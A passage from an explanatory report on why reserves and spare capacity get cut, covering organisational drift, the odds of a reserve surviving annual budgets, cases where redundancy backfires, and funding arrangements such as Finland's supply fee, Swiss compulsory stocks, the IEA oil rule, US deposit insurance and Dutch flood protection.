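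The plan had been to buy whatever was missing quickly, but ministers restricted talks with manufacturers until late 2002 because they did not want to appear committed to war. Sergeant Steven Roberts, a tank commander, had given up his enhanced body armour because there were not enough sets, and was shot dead on 24 March 2003. A coroner later called the delay in supplying the armour inexcusable.

The capital charge was probably only a small part of the cause. The Treasury did not count the charge against departments' binding spending limits until April 2003, after the invasion had begun, so before the war it was mainly a warning of what stocks would soon cost. The ministry had also issued about 200,000 sets of the armour since the Kosovo campaign of 1999 and lost track of many of them. The charge's rate fell to 3.5% in 2003, and the Treasury dropped the charge from budgets in 2010. Two years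 later the audit office found the ministry buying more supplies than it used, so ending the charge had not ensured that the stores held the right things.

### Drift inside organisations

An organisation can also lose its reserves without anyone deciding to cut them. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), where he pictured people at work as moving within three limits. If they spend too much, the organisation goes broke; if the work is too hard, they cannot keep it up; and if they take too many short cuts, there is an accident. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push everyone towards the accident limit, and nobody knows where it is until someone crosses it.

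Backups make the drift harder to notice. Suppose a plant has three separate defences between a fault and a disaster, and each fails 1 time in 10. A fault then causes a disaster 1 time in 1,000. If staff stop maintaining one defence, the risk rises to 1 in 100. With one fault a year, the plant would still run for a century, on average, before a disaster showed that the decision was dangerous. In the meantime, one manager can point to the saving, and another can relax the second defence for the same reason.

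Rasmussen cited the disaster in Bhopal, India, among his examples. Union Carbide's pesticide plant there had several systems to contain a toxic gas leak. By the night of 2 December 1984, the plant had shut down the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, the tower for burning off escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber for neutralising it was on standby. The leak that night killed thousands of people.

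The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called a similar process the "normalization of deviance". Literary Hub describes it as people coming to ignore near misses that should alarm them. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. According to The Space Review, dozens of successful missions before that had hidden major technical and managerial problems.

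This theory is harder to test than the others. Rasmussen and Vaughan reasoned from accidents, and any accident has a history of small relaxations that looks like drift afterwards. Organisations that relaxed just as much but pulled back, or were lucky, are seldom investigated. The theory still clearly implies that an organisation needs to test its backups and count how many would work, because a lack of accidents is almost no evidence that they would.

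### How long a reserve survives

Opponents of a reserve can try to cut it in every annual budget, and they need to succeed only once. If the chance of a cut is 5% each year, the chance that the reserve survives 20 budgets is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The last column of the table gives the chance that a crisis with a 2% yearly probability arrives while the reserve still exists, assuming nobody restores it after a cut.

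| Yearly chance of a cut | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years | Still there when the crisis comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 67% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 51% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 29% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 1% | 17% |

Even if a reserve's supporters win the argument for keeping it in 19 years out of 20, the chance that it is cut before anybody needs it can therefore still be about 70%. A small yearly chance that a new minister, a reorganisation or a bad forecast ends the programme is enough to cause this.

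The chance of a cut varies from year to year. Suppose it is 1% in ordinary years and 30% in a severe budget crisis, and that two such crises occur in 20 years. The reserve then has a 41% chance of lasting all 20 years, not much better than if the risk were 5% every year. California gave up its mobile hospitals during a $26 billion deficit, and Sweden began selling its stocks soon after its financial crisis. Protecting a reserve in the two crisis years would help more than making a good case for it in the other 18, and funding rules that resist cuts are meant to provide that protection.

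If a government always rebuilt a lost reserve after ten years, a reserve with a 5% yearly chance of being cut would last 20 years on average and exist about two-thirds of the time. But governments have mostly rebuilt reserves after a shock, as the United States did with masks and Sweden did after Russia annexed Crimea, so a reserve tends to be missing during the crisis that persuades them to restore it.

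### Which explanation fits which cut?

The timing of a cut helps to identify its cause. If people cut reserves because they are forgetting the danger, reserves should shrink slowly as the last crisis recedes. Cuts caused by a change in the threat should follow news about the threat, and cuts caused by budget pressure should come when money is short, even if people remember the last crisis well.

People still remembered swine flu when the American government chose not to restock its masks, so forgetting does not explain the decision. Competition for money within the CDC explains it better, together with the belief, reasonable except in a pandemic, that the market would supply masks.

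California also cut its mobile hospitals only two years after swine flu, in a year of severe deficit. The deficit can explain why legislators were looking for cuts, but it hardly explains why they chose this one, because the saving was tiny compared with the deficit. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest a reason, which is that voters received no direct payments from the mobile hospitals.

Sweden is the best example of cutting capacity as a rational choice, since its planners were responding to a real fall in the threat. Psychology adds little to that explanation, though the loss of memory later slowed the rebuilding. Germany had similar reasons to give up sirens as air-raid warnings, but the end of the Cold War had not changed the risk of floods.

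Rational choice also explains most of the fall in English hospital beds, but it explains the last part less well. During that part, the harm from each small cut was hard to see, much as Rasmussen described, and the payment system rewarded each cut, so managers could make them without misjudging anything.

In Texas, several explanations fit at once. Power-plant owners protected their equipment after the 1989 freeze and gradually stopped, which looks like fading memory or drift. They also had little money at stake. A plant that kept running through the eight hours of power cuts in 2011 could have earned at most $24,000 per megawatt at the price cap of the time, about a quarter of a year's fixed costs in the earlier example. Owners had no experience of anything like the $630,000 per megawatt that a plant could earn in 2021. An owner who had worked out the odds of a long freeze at the new cap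 would probably have bought the insulation.

Buyers of formula and generic drugs could not see how reliable a manufacturer was and would not pay for reliability, so manufacturers had reason to treat spare capacity as wasteful even if they remembered past shortages and judged the odds of another correctly.

Forgetting cannot explain South Korea's unfinished data centre at Gongju either, because the national network failure of 2023 was still recent when officials gave the centre almost no money for 2025. Cost can explain that decision, but error better explains why G-Drive had no backup copy.

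The American decision to switch off LORAN is the hardest case to classify. By 2010 the lack of users was a good reason to stop transmitting, but the government had helped cause that lack by threatening for years to close the system.

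## When was cutting spare capacity the right decision?

Sweden gave up its food reserves and did not need them for a quarter of a century. Such cuts get little attention because auditors, journalists and researchers usually start from a disaster and work back to the decision that made it worse. Their studies therefore make cutting spare capacity look like a worse choice than it is.

### Cuts that nobody investigates

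Imagine 100 reserves that each cost $10 million a year. Each would prevent a $500 million loss in a crisis that has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so each returns $5 million a year on average, half of what it costs. A government is therefore right to close all 100. Over the next 20 years, about 20 crises will occur and cause $10 billion in losses, but the government will have saved $20 billion. Each crisis may still lead to an inquiry, and investigators will correctly find that officials had closed the reserve people needed, but nobody will investigate the 82 or so reserves that would have sat unused for all 20 years.

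To get an unbiased count, researchers would list every reserve that existed on some past date, such as all the standby programmes in a government's 1990 budget, and follow each one for several decades. They would record its yearly cost, whether officials cut it, whether the crisis it was meant for came, and how much it saved or would have saved. They would also have to look for crises that a reserve stopped so early that nobody noticed, because leaving those out would understate the value of keeping reserves.

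Healy and Malhotra's study of American counties comes close to this design because it included counties that had no disaster. It found that preparedness paid for itself several times over. But flood defences and training leave records in every county, whereas a stockpile is often a line inside a larger programme and can disappear from the accounts without anyone recording a decision to end it.

Some reserves also survive after they have stopped being useful. According to Blanken and Lepore, General Charles Krulack wanted to drop the Hawk anti-aircraft missile as soon as he took command of the US Marine Corps, but it took him four years. He blamed the delay on the arms industry and its political allies. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range ballistic missile, Thor and Jupiter, which one general thought were about as different as a Ford and a Chevrolet. Blanken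 and Lepore consider the pair wasteful and attribute the duplication to each service's wish to grow. Landau might have defended developing both as a hedge in case one failed, but that argument weakens once both missiles work.

### Drugs and masks that went to waste

Britain's stock of the flu drug Tamiflu is a well-known example of a reserve that may not have been worth buying. The National Audit Office reported in 2013 that the health department had spent £424 million on it and written off £74 million of that because hospitals had not kept proper records of how they stored the drug during the 2009 pandemic.

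The larger dispute was over whether the drug did much good. In 2014 the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' flu symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but found no reliable evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A 2015 analysis in *The Lancet*, funded by the manufacturer, Roche, found that it cut hospital admissions by more than half among patients with confirmed flu. The trials mostly covered ordinary winter flu in otherwise healthy people, so they could not show whether the drug would prevent deaths in a severe pandemic.

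A government can reasonably stockpile a drug that might not work. Suppose there was a 20% chance that a pandemic capable of killing 200,000 people in Britain would arrive before the drugs expired. If the drugs prevented 1% of those deaths, and each life saved was worth £2 million, the stockpile was worth £800 million on average, nearly twice its price. It would break even if the drugs prevented about 0.5% of the deaths. But if they prevented none, the whole sum was wasted, however likely the pandemic was. Better trials would have cost far less than the stockpile, and officials could have demanded them before buying it.

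Protective equipment lost more money. Britain's health department spent about £12 billion on it in 2020–21 and wrote off £8.7 billion of its value in the same year's accounts. The loss had four parts:

| Reason for the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market prices fell after the purchase | £4.7 billion |
| Unsuitable for health and social care | £2.6 billion |
| More than anyone would use before it expired | £0.75 billion |
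| Unusable for any purpose | £0.67 billion |

Critics of stockpiling can fairly cite only the £0.75 billion, which is less than a tenth of the total. Most of the rest came from buying in a panic from suppliers that officials had no time to check, and a reserve bought in advance would have avoided some of it.

### Backups that make things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could leave the sites less secure. One reason was that an added safeguard can itself cause a disaster, for example if a new guard is working for the terrorists.

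He illustrated this with aircraft engines, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. He assumed that 40% of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the other engines too. If each engine also fails on 1 flight in 100, which is far too high for a real engine but makes the sums easy, a single-engine aircraft is lost on 100 flights in 10,000. The figure is about 80 with two engines, 120 with three and 159 with four. The third engine helps only in the very rare case where the other two both fail without destroying it, and it adds its own 40-in-10,000 chance of destroying them. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its long-range 777 two engines.

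In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. Downer notes that the industry had considered losing all three impossible and had not trained pilots for it. The crew steered by varying the power of the remaining engines, and some passengers survived the crash landing.

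When a system has a backup, someone or something has to decide which unit has failed. In January 1989, the crew of a British Midland 737 shut down the healthy engine instead of the damaged one, and more than 40 people died when the aircraft crashed at Kegworth in England. The vibration gauges had correctly shown which engine was damaged, but such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable. Duplicating the part that makes this decision doesn't solve the problem, because another part then has to choose between the duplicates.

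Sagan's other two reasons concern how people change their behaviour when they know they have a backup. Guards may be less alert if they expect a colleague to notice an intruder. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that the result depends heavily on that assumption. The table shows the chance that at least one guard responds under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's alternatives.

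| Guards | Each newcomer takes 15 points off everyone | Each newcomer makes everyone 15% less effective | Each newcomer makes everyone 5% less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn noted that no public data showed which column was closest to the truth. The effect might even run the other way. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. He proposed measuring the effect in the mock attacks the plants already staged. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force built on Sagan's ideas. Infiltration made security worse as the force grew, and guards who slacked off made it worse still. But a simulation built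 from a theory cannot show how strong these effects are in a real plant.

Sagan's third reason was that a backup encourages people to take more risk. He applied it to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986 when rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the rocket's manufacturer, had warned that the cold might make the main ring slower to seal. Four senior managers dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second ring behind it, but the cold had stiffened both. In the simulation, this kind of overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system closer to a breakdown.

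Duplicate government offices, like guards, can slacken when each relies on the others. Ting built a mathematical model in which agencies choose how hard to work and may want different policies from the politician who oversees them. Several agencies could do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others. For example, one agency that does a job properly 90% of the time is more reliable than two that each drop to 60%, since those two both fail 16% of the time if their failures are independent. Duplication did help when the politician and the agencies wanted different things, but it helped less if even one agency roughly shared the politician's aims. It could be unnecessary if the politician could take the job away from an agency. Landau had treated each office's reliability as fixed, so his case for duplicates holds best where the offices can't rely on each other to do the work.

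Duplicate agencies can also cost outsiders money. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links overlapping agencies to higher compliance costs in partnerships between the Chinese state and private contractors.

The Challenger disaster also led the political scientist Larry Heimann to extend Landau's theory. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993), he considered two opposite mistakes NASA can make, launching a shuttle it should have held back and holding back one that was safe to launch. Suppose a safety office wrongly approves 10% of dangerous launches and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. If three such offices work independently and all must approve, only 0.1% of dangerous launches go ahead, but 14% of safe ones are blocked. If any one of the three can approve a launch, hardly any safe launches are blocked, but 27% of dangerous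 ones go ahead. An extra office is therefore a backup against one mistake but makes the other more likely.

Repeated reviews of South Korea's backup data centre at Gongju protected the government from paying for a bad project, but they were also part of the reason the centre was unfinished when the fire broke out.

### Switching suppliers instead of holding stock

A reserve only has to last until something else can replace what was lost. Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's imported gas in 2021 and stopped deliveries through its main pipeline at the end of August 2022. Germany got through the next winter without rationing. Companies bought gas elsewhere at very high prices, factories and households used less, and a floating import terminal opened that December, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. But gas that the government had ordered companies to store over the summer covered part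 of the gap.

In early 2020, China closed many factories to contain COVID-19, one to two months before the pandemic shut down production elsewhere. *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022) compares French firms that bought parts or materials from China with similar firms that bought them from other countries. From February to June, domestic sales of the firms that bought from China fell by 5.5% and their exports by 5% relative to the others. A 2021 draft of the study covers about 33,000 firms, of which nearly 15,000 bought from China. The gap was widest in April, at 15% for exports, and had closed by June. There was no such gap a year earlier, so the usual Chinese New Year slowdown does not explain it.

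Firms that had already spread their purchases over several countries did no better than those that had not, because firms that had relied on China alone found new suppliers once the factories closed. Switching suppliers reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Firms with large inventories did better, and their exports showed no statistically significant fall.

Inventories worked, but they may not have been worth their cost. Suppose a firm has sales of €100 million a year and spends €50 million on materials. A 5.5% fall in sales over five months costs it €2.3 million in revenue, or about €0.7 million in profit if it keeps 30 cents of each euro. An extra month of materials is worth €4.2 million and costs €0.6 million a year to hold, at 15% for storage, interest and spoilage. Even if that stock prevented the whole loss, it would pay only if such a disruption came almost every year. If the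 firm stocked only the tenth of its materials that came from China, the holding cost would fall to €0.06 million a year, and one disruption in 11 years would justify it. Firms were probably right to keep little stock of easily replaced goods.

Maxime Bonelli, who discussed the study at a Franco-German seminar in 2021, asked whether its findings would hold outside the pandemic. The disruption was short, and manufacturers' stocks had fallen to historic lows by 2021. A two-month buffer would run out long before the end of an 18-month disruption. Inoue, Murase and Todo (2021) simulated 1.6 million Japanese firms in *Do economic effects of the anti-COVID-19 lockdowns in different regions interact* and found that a region's losses depended largely on how easily firms could replace its suppliers. Many French manufacturers could replace their suppliers relatively easily, but this was almost impossible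 for a hospital that needed saline.

### Four questions to ask before a cut

Whether a reserve is worth keeping depends on how likely the crisis is, how fast replacements can arrive, whether the crisis would also disable the reserve, and whether the reserve will work when needed. The break-even rule combines these four factors. Suppose a reserve costs $10 million a year, the crisis has a 2% yearly chance, and each week of shortage costs $100 million. If replacements take ten weeks, a perfect reserve is worth $20 million a year. If there is a 30% chance that the crisis disables the reserve and a 20% chance that poor upkeep has ruined it, the value falls to $11.2 million, barely above its cost. If suppliers could deliver in eight weeks, the value would fall to about $9 million, and closing the reserve would be right.

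| Reserve | Chance of the crisis | Time to replace | Disabled by the same event? | Would it have worked? | Right to go without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish food stocks | Low in the 1990s | About ten years; planners assumed one | No | Probably | Yes, until 2014 |
| American N95 masks | Several pandemics a century | Months | No | Yes, if in date | No |
| California's mobile hospitals | Pandemic or earthquake | Months | No | Yes, if staffed and maintained | No, at $5.8 million a year |
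| More unprotected gas plants in Texas | A bad freeze about once a decade | Years | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| LORAN | Unknown | More than ten years | No | Only for users with receivers | Hard to say |
| A second copy of G-Drive | A serious fire is rare | Impossible | No, if kept elsewhere | Yes, if tested | No |

The only factor officials have to forecast is the chance of the crisis. They can check the others in calm times, for example by asking suppliers for delivery times and tracing what the reserve shares with the main system. Finding out whether a backup works takes a realistic trial. Brooker (2019), an engineer, points out that a standby database takes over with empty memory caches and may be much slower than the one it replaces, so a test that only checks whether it starts can miss the problem. NASA's design guidance recommends introducing faults on purpose, including several at once,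 to see whether the backup keeps working.

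## Which arrangements kept standby capacity funded for decades?

When Sweden sold its emergency stocks in the 1990s, Finland kept its own. Finland pays for them with *ring-fenced funding*, which is money the government can legally spend on only one purpose. Switzerland requires companies to hold emergency stocks, oil-importing countries have agreed by treaty to hold oil reserves, American banks pay into an insurance fund, and the Dutch pay a tax for their dikes. These arrangements have lasted for decades, though most have run down or nearly ended at some point.

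### Finland's energy fee

Finnish energy users pay a *strategic stockpile fee* along with their energy tax. The money goes into the National Emergency Supply Fund, which is outside the national budget, so closing a grain store would not directly free any money for schools or tax cuts. The National Emergency Supply Agency runs the Fund and uses it to store goods such as fuel and grain. According to the agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*, the fee raised €36.4 million in 2025. Stockpiling cost €40 million in total, and €4.53 per resident excluding capital costs. The agency bought goods worth €170 million and had a turnover of €165 million, because it sells old stock and replaces it.

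Ring-fencing did not stop the fee from losing value. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) reports that the fee's yearly income had almost halved since the early 2000s after inflation. The law set the fee in cents per unit of energy, so its value fell as prices rose. The agency ran persistent deficits and gave up measures it considered important, although parliament had never voted for a cut.

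Other public bodies had also begun to rely on the Fund. It paid the salaries of officials at the national cyber security centre. The auditors doubted that it should support the authorities' radio network without closer scrutiny. They also found that the chief executive decided nearly all of the agency's internal guidelines, and that the board had little say over the companies the agency owned.

A law that took effect on 1 April 2026 moved the fee from fossil fuels, which Finns are using less, to electricity, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026). The fee should raise about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027, or about €16 per resident, according to the agency's *Funding*. The Fund can also borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission. But the agency's running costs, about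 €25 million a year, now come from the ordinary budget, where they compete with other spending. The economic affairs ministry supervises the agency, and a steering group from all the ministries now helps set its strategy.

The agency's best-known failure came in the spring of 2020. Finland had protective equipment in store when COVID-19 arrived, and the government began handing it out in March. The agency then rushed to buy more, agreeing deals worth about €10 million with two Finnish businesspeople who were not established medical suppliers. A plane from China delivered two million surgical masks on 7 April, but tests showed they were unfit for hospitals. The chief executive resigned within days. The stockpile had worked as intended, but money was misspent in the kind of panic buying that cost Britain far more.

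### Switzerland's compulsory stocks

Switzerland requires private companies to own and store reserves of food, fuel, fertiliser and medicines, and the government decides which goods and how much, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Strategic stockpiling*. A company can sell its oldest rice or heating oil in the normal course of business as long as the required quantity stays in store.

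The companies buy the goods with bank loans that the government guarantees. Each industry can also set up a guarantee fund to pay for warehouse rent, insurance and other costs, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Funding of compulsory stocks*. Importers pay into these funds and pass the cost on in their prices. Swissinfo puts the cost at CHF 14 per inhabitant a year, or roughly CHF 120 million in total. Because this cost is not in the federal budget, ministers would not save money by cutting it.

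Under the *National Economic Supply Act* (2016), a company needs written permission from the federal office to reduce its stock, and must first repay the matching part of its loan. The office monitors the stocks and has reported on them every four years. If a guarantee fund runs short, the Act requires the industry to find a remedy before it can turn to the government.

Switzerland's compulsory stockpile system has defenders among the people who sell and use the goods. In 2019 the government planned to drop coffee from the list of stockpiled goods because it has almost no calories. Suppliers and consumers protested, and the government gave way, partly on "psychological grounds", according to SwissCommunity's *Switzerland's emergency stocks*. But when the government proposed a larger grain reserve, which would have cost an extra CHF 17 million a year plus a one-time CHF 84 million, the body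 representing the stockholding companies rejected it, as The Swiss Times' *Criticism of Worst-Case Scenario for More Grain in Compulsory Storage* reports. The system is therefore hard to cut or expand, and it can keep goods that would hardly matter in a crisis.

Switzerland came close to ending its requirement to build bomb shelters. Since the 1960s the law has required people who build new homes to include a shelter or pay a fee instead, and the country has roughly as many shelter places as residents. Most owners use the shelters as cellars. On 9 March 2011 the lower house of parliament voted to end the requirement. Two days later an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The upper house then refused to end the requirement, and the lower house agreed to keep it that summer.

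From 2012 the duty covered only larger buildings. The government had proposed something similar before the accident, so the upper house might have insisted on it anyway. Still, the vote had gone the other way when nobody was thinking about a nuclear accident, though the chance of one in Switzerland was much the same on 9 March as on 12 March.

### The 90-day oil rule

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is a group of 32 oil-consuming countries, founded in 1974 after an Arab oil embargo. Each member must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, based on the previous year. The IEA deducts 10% from each country's stocks for oil that can't be extracted from the tanks. A country with net imports of a million barrels a day therefore needs 100 million barrels in storage to be credited with the required 90 million.

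Members choose how to meet the rule and who pays. Some governments buy the oil themselves, while others make oil companies hold it, and drivers then pay through the price of fuel. The commercial stocks of refineries and traders also count. This keeps the rule cheap, but part of the reserve is then oil the industry needs for daily work. A country can also buy *tickets*, which are rights to buy oil that somebody else is storing, sometimes abroad.

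The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes each member's oil stocks every month but cannot fine members that hold less than the required 90 days of net imports. Australia fell below that level in 2012 and stayed there for more than a decade. European Union law has a similar rule, and the European Commission can take governments that break it to court.

Another gap in the rule is that a country that exports more oil than it imports does not have to hold a reserve. The United States became a net exporter in 2020 and is now exempt. Yet its agreed share of any joint release is just over 40%, according to GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), an audit of the American reserve.

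### How Congress sold American oil

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve stores crude oil in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana. Congress authorised it in 1975, and it held nearly 727 million barrels at its peak in 2010. Taxpayers bought the oil, so Congress can sell it. Congress has ordered the sale of almost 170 million barrels, including 119 million sold between 2017 and 2023 to pay for spending unrelated to the reserve and 22 million sold to pay for repairs to it.

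These sales were attractive because Congress counts the proceeds against new spending, so a bill can appear to add nothing to the deficit, as the National Taxpayers Union's *A Legislative ATM* explains. The union campaigns for lower spending, but the accounting rule is not in dispute. The lost protection appears nowhere in the bill. The British capital charge worked in the opposite way, by making departments pay for holding stores, but it had the same effect on the stores.

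There was a respectable case for selling some of the oil reserve. American net imports were about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2017, so 90 days' worth was roughly 340 million barrels, about half of what the government held. But nobody had worked out how much the country needed. GAO found that Congress has still not set a target size, and that the Department of Energy last completed a long-term review in 2016. In May 2026 the law still required the sale of another 92.6 million barrels by 2031, though the president wanted to fill the reserve. Filling it would take 250 million barrels, and Congress had provided $171 million, enough to buy about two million.

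The equipment at the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve has also decayed. A $1.4 billion renovation has run years late and dropped one of the four sites. At another, the contractor fitted some valve controls too high to reach without a ladder. The reserve's largest test so far was the release of 180 million barrels after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when it delivered about a million barrels a day. It has never had to deliver its design rate of 4.4 million.

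### What the oil stocks did in 2026

The war in Iran began on 28 February 2026 and blocked most tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil, by far the largest of their six joint releases. Their pledges totaled 426 million, according to the IEA (2026). About 280 million came from government stocks, 119 million from stocks that companies held under legal orders, and the rest from extra production.

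By mid-October the members had released about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That is an average of 1.5 million barrels a day since March. Gulf producers had lost about 14 million barrels a day, according to IENE's *IEA Forecasts Chance of Critically Low Stockpiles Before Peak Summer Demand* (2026), so the stocks replaced roughly a tenth of the loss. An IEA official said lower demand had done the most to balance the market.

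Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from about $70 a barrel before the war to more than $126, and was just under $94 in June. Soon after the release of emergency stocks began, the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, said it had helped restrain the rise, according to WDEF's *IEA says emergency oil stocks could be tapped again if needed*. That is plausible, but he was judging his own agency's decision, and nobody can observe what the price would have been without the release.

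Diesel ran short even where crude did not, because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. About 70% of the oil pledged in March was crude, which is little help when refineries cannot process it. Diesel prices reached records in many markets, and in October IEA members agreed to release their remaining diesel first, according to Occhino's *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (2026). Members still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks, including more than 200 million of diesel. The IEA does not expect diesel stocks to recover before the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *IEA Says Diesel Stock Recovery Unlikely Before Second Half of 2027* (2026).

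The American oil reserve shrank from 413 million barrels in December 2025 to 270.5 million on 27 November 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix* (2026). It had last been that low in 1982, when the government was still filling it. Occhino expected it to end at about 243 million. If Congress had not sold 119 million barrels for other purposes, it would end at about 362 million. Unlike those sales, much of this year's fall should reverse, because the government is lending the oil and companies must return it later with some extra.

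### American deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, now up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. It began insuring deposits in 1934, after thousands of banks had failed in the Depression. Banks pay premiums into a fund, which the FDIC keeps in government bonds. The Government Accountability Office audits the fund's accounts every year. The FDIC can also borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury.

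The FDIC's deposit insurance fund ran out of money in 1991, after a wave of bank failures. Congress had set a target of $1.25 for every $100 of insured deposits, and high premiums brought the fund back to it by 1995. Congress had meant the target as a minimum, but a 1996 law in effect made it a maximum by barring the FDIC from charging sound, well-run banks while the fund was above it. From 1996 to 2006, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing. New banks joined for free, and existing banks could take in more deposits without paying into the fund.

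Bankers had an argument for zero premiums, since the deposit insurance fund had reached the level that Congress thought sufficient and a bank could lend the money instead of handing it to the government. But premiums fell to zero in the years when banks could most easily have paid them. A law signed in February 2006, about two years before the crisis, restored the FDIC's power to charge every bank.

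Almost 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013. At the end of 2009 the FDIC's insurance fund was $20.9 billion in deficit, including the losses the FDIC expected from future failures. An annual premium of 5 cents per $100 during the decade when most banks paid nothing, on average insured deposits of roughly $3.3 trillion, would have raised about $16.5 billion, most of that gap. Instead the FDIC charged an emergency premium in 2009 and made banks pay three years' premiums in advance, about $46 billion, in the middle of a recession.

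No depositor lost insured money, and the FDIC did not have to borrow from the Treasury. It could collect from the surviving banks after the disaster, an approach that works for money but would not have worked for masks in 2020. In 2010 Congress raised the fund's minimum to 1.35% of insured deposits and removed the cap, and the FDIC set a long-term goal of 2%. A surge in deposits in 2020 pushed the fund below the minimum again, and the bank failures of 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank's, reduced it further. By the end of September 2025 it held about $150 billion, or 1.4% of insured deposits.

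### The Dutch water boards and the Delta Fund

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and local water boards have looked after its dikes since the thirteenth century. Voters elect most members of today's 21 boards, which set their own taxes and raise more than €3 billion a year. The same taxes pay for sewage treatment and for pumping water out of low-lying land, so taxpayers benefit even in years without a storm.

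Dutch water boards had levied local taxes for seven centuries, but this did not prevent the flood of 1 February 1953, which killed 1,836 people in the south-west of the Netherlands. There were then more than 2,500 boards, many of them too small to maintain their dikes properly. Johan van Veen, a government engineer, had warned that the dikes were too low. After the flood, the state built the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers, and merged the boards over the following decades.

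People along the rivers also became less afraid of flooding. Residents who wanted to protect the landscape delayed work to strengthen the dikes for years, until high water in 1995 forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes. The work then went ahead quickly.

In 2008 a Dutch government commission proposed a flood protection fund with its own income, from loans and part of the country's natural gas revenue. The Delta Act, in force since 2012, created a Delta Fund but gave it no such income. The fund receives between €1 billion and €2 billion from the state budget each year and can carry over what it does not spend. A cabinet can still reduce the yearly payment but must do so openly, and an independent Delta Commissioner publishes a programme for the money every September. The state once paid for the whole national programme of dike strengthening, but since 2014 the water boards have paid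 half.

Dutch flood law sets a level of protection rather than a budget. By 2050 nobody behind the main dikes should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. The water boards must check their dikes against the standards at least every 12 years and report to the minister. If the sea rises, the same standard requires higher dikes, and a government that wanted to spend less would have to change the law or publicly miss the target. Engineers also close the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam, every September as a rehearsal, whether or not there is a storm.

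### What the survivors have in common

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can cut it | Use in ordinary times | Who checks | Worst lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish supply fund | Energy users | Parliament, or inflation | Agency sells and replaces stock | Ministry, state auditors | Fee income nearly halved |
| Swiss compulsory stocks | Buyers of the goods | Government | Companies trade from them | Federal office | Kept goods of little use |
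| Swiss shelters | Builders | Parliament | Cellars | Local authorities | Lower house voted to end the duty |
| IEA 90-day rule | Taxpayers or fuel buyers | Each government, in breach of the treaty | Commercial stocks count | IEA, monthly | Australia short for over a decade |
| US oil reserve | Taxpayers | Congress and president | Loans to oil companies | GAO | 119 million barrels sold for other spending |
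| US deposit insurance | Banks | Congress | Fund earns interest | GAO, yearly | Most banks paid nothing for ten years |
| Dutch flood protection | Local and national taxpayers | Boards, cabinet and parliament | Dikes and pumps work daily | Boards, minister | Flood of 1953 |

If we look only at reserves that lasted, we will find features they share, some of which may have had nothing to do with their survival. A reserve with a 5% chance of abolition every year has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. Out of 65 such reserves, about five would last that long by luck, and people could easily credit all five to good design.

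Changes within each case are better evidence, because one feature changes while the country and institution stay the same. After Congress stopped the banks' premiums, the fund was too small for the next crisis. When inflation eroded the Finnish fee, the agency gave up projects without any other part of the system failing first. *Own revenue* therefore seems to matter, but it protects a reserve only if the rate rises with costs.

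A reserve with its own revenue can still fail. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, the FDIC's counterpart for savings institutions, was founded in 1934 and funded by premiums from the institutions whose deposits it insured. It became insolvent in the 1980s, after regulators had let bankrupt institutions stay open and take bigger risks. Congress abolished it in 1989, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. A reserve can also last without its own revenue. Germany, for example, has paid for its grain reserves with ordinary federal money.

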